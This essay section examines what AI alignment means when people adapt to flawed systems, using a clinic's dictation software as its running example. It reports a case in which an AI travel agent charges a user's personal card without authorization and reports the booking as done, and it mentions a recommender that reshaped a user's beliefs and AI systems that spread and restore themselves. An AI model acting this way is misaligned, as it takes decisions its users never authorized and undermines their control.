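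A more common approach treats alignment as matching people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this view, under which a system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) in Munich observes that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that matching preferences also means matching values. If the nurses' only relevant preference is for an accurate transcript, the software satisfies it equally well whether they adjusted to the software or it was adjusted to them.

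Preference matching has a further problem when developers infer preferences from choices. They often assume that a person picks an option *c* with a probability that rises with its value to her, *U*(*c*):

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* *U*(*c*))

Here *β* measures how reliably a nurse picks the better option. Suppose *β* is 1 and she dictates 20 percent of her notes and types the rest. The formula implies that dictating is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units, less to her than typing. That may be true of dictating to software that misunderstands her. But she might dictate everything if the software understood her, and a company that concluded she dislikes dictation in general would see no reason to improve the software.

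The philosopher Iason Gabriel compares several possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, informed desires, interests and values. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the weaknesses of each. One objection to using preferences is that they adapt to circumstances, so they are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve. Gabriel favors values, meaning moral beliefs and principles, although this leaves open which values count and who chooses them. He and Geoff Keeling later proposed using principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

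A value-based account can distinguish the two ways of reaching 5 percent. If people think that nurses shouldn't have to hide where they come from to do their jobs, software that works only when they hide it is poorly aligned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal allows a similar distinction. They propose that each system meet standards that suit its social role and that have been negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A standard for medical dictation could set a maximum error rate for ordinary, unrehearsed speech in every dialect common among the staff.

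Other accounts apply alignment to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a system can do exactly what the organization running it wants and still lead to bad outcomes, because the organization's goals may conflict with other people's. For example, a social media company reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily active users, which financial markets then reduce to quarterly revenue. They want to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value. For the clinic, this would mean judging the software along with the contract that paid for it, the nurses' workload and the patients' records.

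| What alignment means | Did retraining improve it? | Did the nurses' adjustment improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system tries to do what people want | No, it improved ability | No |
| Outputs match preferences | Yes | Yes |
| The system acts in line with values | Yes, if people value being understood as they are | Not if it conflicts with those values |
| The whole arrangement serves people | Probably | Only if the benefit outweighs the burden |

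Judging the whole arrangement considers the most factors, but the result is hard to act on. If the clinic's records are accurate but its nurses are exhausted, the engineers still need to know whether to change the software.

Großmann adds that a claim of misalignment is testable only if people specify the target in advance. Otherwise, they can call almost any bad result unintended afterward. The clinic could make the opposite mistake if it asks the nurses what they want only after they have adjusted, because it may take what they have learned to tolerate for what they wanted all along. It could avoid this by asking them before the software arrives what would count as working. But a year's experience may also give them good reasons to change their answer.

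### The case for adjustment on both sides

Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers, mostly from 2019 to early 2024, and found that research often treats alignment as a fixed, one-way task of fitting AI to people. They propose "bidirectional" alignment, which also includes helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI. A nurse could adapt in this sense by learning which drug names the software confuses and checking them every time. Someone who has stopped noticing the mistakes has also adapted, but can no longer criticize the software.

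People often need to adjust because they can't know what they want from a new tool until they have used it. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who trusts an AI coding assistant at first, checks its work more carefully after some errors, and relaxes again as it proves reliable. They argue that developers should judge how such a partnership performs over time instead of rating each answer separately. An answer the programmer likes now can make later work worse if it leads her to rely on the assistant too much, and a question that annoys her can prevent a mistake.

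Chen and colleagues say that a person and an AI complement each other when they do better together than either would alone. A nurse typing records alone might make four mistakes per record, while unchecked software makes ten. If the two together make one, learning to work with the software is worthwhile. If they make six, the nurse would do better without it, however smoothly they cooperate. Their proposal draws on earlier research and a workshop with 70 participants, but they haven't yet shown that training an AI this way works better.

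Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, accept that people and AI agents adjust to each other but deny that human adaptation is alignment in itself. They care whether people's expectations match what the agent can do and whether people can revise their habits. In one of their examples, an employee lets her AI travel agent charge her own card once because her company's payment account is unavailable. The agent suggests the same card for the next trip, and she accepts because it is convenient. Before long, she is routinely lending her employer money and filling in forms to get it back. The agent's record would show only successful bookings and repeated approvals. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent should ask her whether to switch back once the company account works again.

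Mutual adjustment may also not last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competition between AI systems that spend some of their resources helping people and systems that spend everything on spreading. Helpful systems spread more slowly in normal times. But copies of the same model can all fail at once, and people can then choose which systems to restore.

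A simplified version shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, a selfish system doubles its number of copies and a helpful one increases its number by 80 percent. In the remaining year, every copy fails, and only those that people restore survive. The helpful system grows more over the ten years if people restore its copies at more than (2/1.8)<sup>9</sup>, or about 2.6, times the rate at which they restore the selfish system's. Restoring 60 percent of the helpful copies would be enough if people restored 20 percent of the selfish ones, but not if they restored 30 percent.

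In the full model, the advantage of helping people disappears if they can't tell the systems apart well enough or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. People may also stop trying to tell them apart, since everyone shares the benefits but only some do the work. Lo and Zhao don't consider accommodation, but it could add to the problem, because users who adjust until a poor system seems to work as well as a good one have less reason to support the good one.

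### Satisfied because they ask for less

In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster used this story to illustrate a kind of adaptive preference, a preference that has changed to fit the options a person has. In his account, the change happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

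The clinic's software could benefit from a change like this. Imagine a nurse who wants to dictate 100 notes a week but gets only 60 usable ones. She stops dictating notes with unusual drug names, and a year later 57 of the 60 notes she still dictates are usable. The success rate has risen from 60 to 95 percent, although she gets three fewer usable notes each week. If she has stopped wanting to dictate the others, she may say in a survey that she is more satisfied.

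The economist Amartya Sen raised the same difficulty about much graver losses. He wrote that someone hungry, ill and without shelter may still score well on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). He concluded that happiness and satisfied desires are poor measures of how well people's lives are going. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are bad grounds for social policy. She proposes that governments secure a list of central capabilities, or things people are able to do, and let each person choose whether to use them. In the clinic, this would mean asking whether nurses could dictate in their own dialects, even if some chose not to.

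There is some evidence that disadvantage shapes people's aspirations. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. A school that recorded only their choices would have concluded that the poorer children were less interested in studying.

But outsiders can also see adaptive preferences where there are none. Robeyns cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warnings that observers may blame someone's psychology for a limit that her circumstances impose, miss a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. A nurse who types her notes, for example, may simply want privacy on a crowded ward.

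Khader also defines adaptive preferences differently from Elster, because she thinks his account doesn't fit every case that people usually call an adaptive preference. For her, an adaptive preference must conflict with a person's basic flourishing, have formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and be one the person wouldn't have formed in better conditions. Typing the notes with drug names hardly meets that standard, and neither do most small adjustments people make for machines. The objection is much stronger for a patient who stops calling the clinic because its voice assistant never understands him.

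### Why some adapted preferences deserve respect

Nussbaum accepts that children who wish they could fly are better off when they eventually get over it. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey uses such cases to defend adaptation. People who go on wanting what they can't have suffer disappointment, waste effort and depend on others for their happiness. The Stoics and Epicureans therefore advised people to give up such desires. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation" and thinks it is often reasonable, even when people do it without much thought.

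Breakey separates changed preferences from other responses that critics group with them. The fox's mistake is to adopt a false belief about the grapes, when it could simply have stopped wanting them. Some people keep their desires but decide that nothing they do will help, or that their wishes don't matter. Breakey classes Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage, as resignation rather than a changed preference, because Vasanti still thought the abuse was painful and bad.

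These differences matter for the speech studies, in which most of the Black Americans who had changed how they spoke to their devices said that it bothered them. They hadn't come to prefer speaking that way, so a company could have discovered the problem by asking. A survey is less useful if speakers believe that their own dialect is at fault, because that belief, which is false like the fox's, may lead them to excuse the software's errors.

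As Breakey explains it, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however the preference began. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. She still loves the game as an adult, and taking it away would harm her. Likewise, a nurse who learned to speak slowly for the software may come to like speaking that way because her patients understand her better too.

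Breakey argues that such preferences give others good reason to respect what a person agrees to for herself, but are not a good basis for deciding what opportunities other people should get. If the present nurses are content to speak slowly, the clinic can let them. But it can't infer that the nurses it hires next year would also be content, or that the software company doesn't need to accommodate their dialects.

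### Is this only a matter of competence?

An engineer could reply that most of these adaptations have nothing to do with alignment. Lane markings, labeled buttons and clear speech help systems that aren't yet good enough at their tasks. A web agent that can't find the "Buy now" button isn't pursuing the wrong goal, and labeling the button won't bring its goals any closer to the user's.

This is right about the button. If every such repair counted as alignment, so would repainting a road, and researchers would need a new word for the problem of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Christiano's definition keeps the two problems separate, so a company couldn't present better lane markings alone as progress toward trustworthy AI.

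But knowing that a system lacks competence doesn't settle who should make up for it. Suppose that 20,000 nurses use the dictation software and each spends two extra minutes a day, 250 days a year, on speaking carefully, or about 167,000 hours a year in total. If retraining the software would cost $1 million and make the extra care unnecessary, the nurses are giving up an hour for every $6 the company saves in the first year. The company may never have discussed whether an hour of a nurse's time is worth more than that, but it acts as if it isn't. Austin's school district and Waymo disagreed over a similar question, whether the company should keep its cars off the road during school bus hours until they reliably stopped for the buses.

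A competent system can also make such decisions itself. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, an AI travel agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card without asking, and reports that the flight is booked. It completes the task well, but it also decides who pays, which the user never authorized it to do.

### Four conditions for acceptable adaptation

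People's adaptation counts more in a system's favor when they would endorse the change if they knew the alternatives, they can refuse it, someone keeps track of its downsides, and the system still behaves acceptably if people stop adapting.

The conditions on endorsement and refusal come from the literature. Besides Bruckner's test, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a formal version of endorsement. They argue that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its way by changing what they want. They would allow a course of events *τ* only if

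*D*(*τ*; *θ*<sub>T</sub>) ≤ *ε*

where *θ*<sub>T</sub> stands for the person's preferences at the end, *D* for how strongly she would then prefer a readily available alternative, and *ε* for how much regret is tolerable. The weakness is that the system may have shaped *θ*<sub>T</sub>. Bob, the man whom a recommender turned into a believer in conspiracy theories, would have no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. For the nurses, a practical test would be to let them use software that understands their normal speech for a month and then ask whether they want to go back.

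*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) supports the condition on refusal. It draws on Sen and Nussbaum to argue that getting what they appear to want isn't enough, and that people also need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the freedom to revise their goals, and a part in governing the systems that shape their choices.

The conditions on costs and on what happens when people stop adapting are proposals based on the cases. In the break-even examples, a developer can choose the more expensive solution when other people pay for it. Brad Templeton wanted road crews to report closures to driverless cars, but insisted that the cars still be able to detect the cones.

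| Adaptation | Would people endorse it? | Can they refuse? | Does someone count the costs? | What if people stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the floor for a robot vacuum | Many owners did | Yes | Yes, the household that benefits | The robot gets stuck |
| Changing one's speech for a voice assistant | Many disliked it | Sometimes, by typing | Rarely | Errors return |
| Keeping out of the roadway for cars in the 1920s | People disagreed | Less and less | Hardly at all | Cars hit people |
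| Reporting road closures to driverless cars | Probably | Not if the law requires it | A road agency could | Safe if the cars can detect the cones |
| Adding tools for agents to a website | Many shops did | Yes | The shop counts its own | Agents use the ordinary page more slowly |
| Spelling names for the passport strip | Probably | No | Partly | An officer has to type in the name |

The robot vacuum does well on every condition, and changing one's speech does badly on most of them. The passport strip is harder to judge. A traveler named Søren can't refuse to be SOEREN on the strip, but few people would call the system unjust for that. Shared systems often can't let each person opt out, so the condition on refusal is more reasonable for them if it can be met collectively, for example by voting to repeal a rule or letting it expire after a trial. Travelers have little say even collectively,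 because their governments agreed on the passport standard with each other. The strip is tolerable mainly because it requires so little of travelers.

Counting the work of adapting doesn't guarantee that anyone will reduce it. A company could calculate the nurses' 167,000 hours, publish the figure and leave the software as it is. The condition does make it harder to claim that the arrangement takes little effort, and it gives the clinic a number to use in negotiating the next contract.

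The condition about what happens when people stop adapting can't be absolute either. Trains would kill people who stopped keeping off the tracks, yet few would say that trains should therefore stop running. Tracks at least show people where the danger is, but a dictation system gives no such warning. Its users are also most likely to stop adapting when they are tired, frightened or new, which in a clinic may be when a mistake does the most harm. The software could mark words it can't reliably recognize instead of guessing. The clinic could also have nurses speak normally for one day a month and check how many errors get into the records.

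Meeting all four conditions still wouldn't prove that a system is aligned. A swindler might gladly learn to speak slowly so that his software will write fraudulent letters, and his adaptation would meet every condition even though the letters would harm other people. The conditions only help us judge how strongly a good fit between a system and its users counts in the system's favor. If the clinic's nurses know the alternatives, could refuse and still choose to speak carefully, the 5 percent error rate is fair evidence that the arrangement suits them. The software company should still advertise the 10 percent error rate for their ordinary speech, because the next clinic's nurses will start at that rate.
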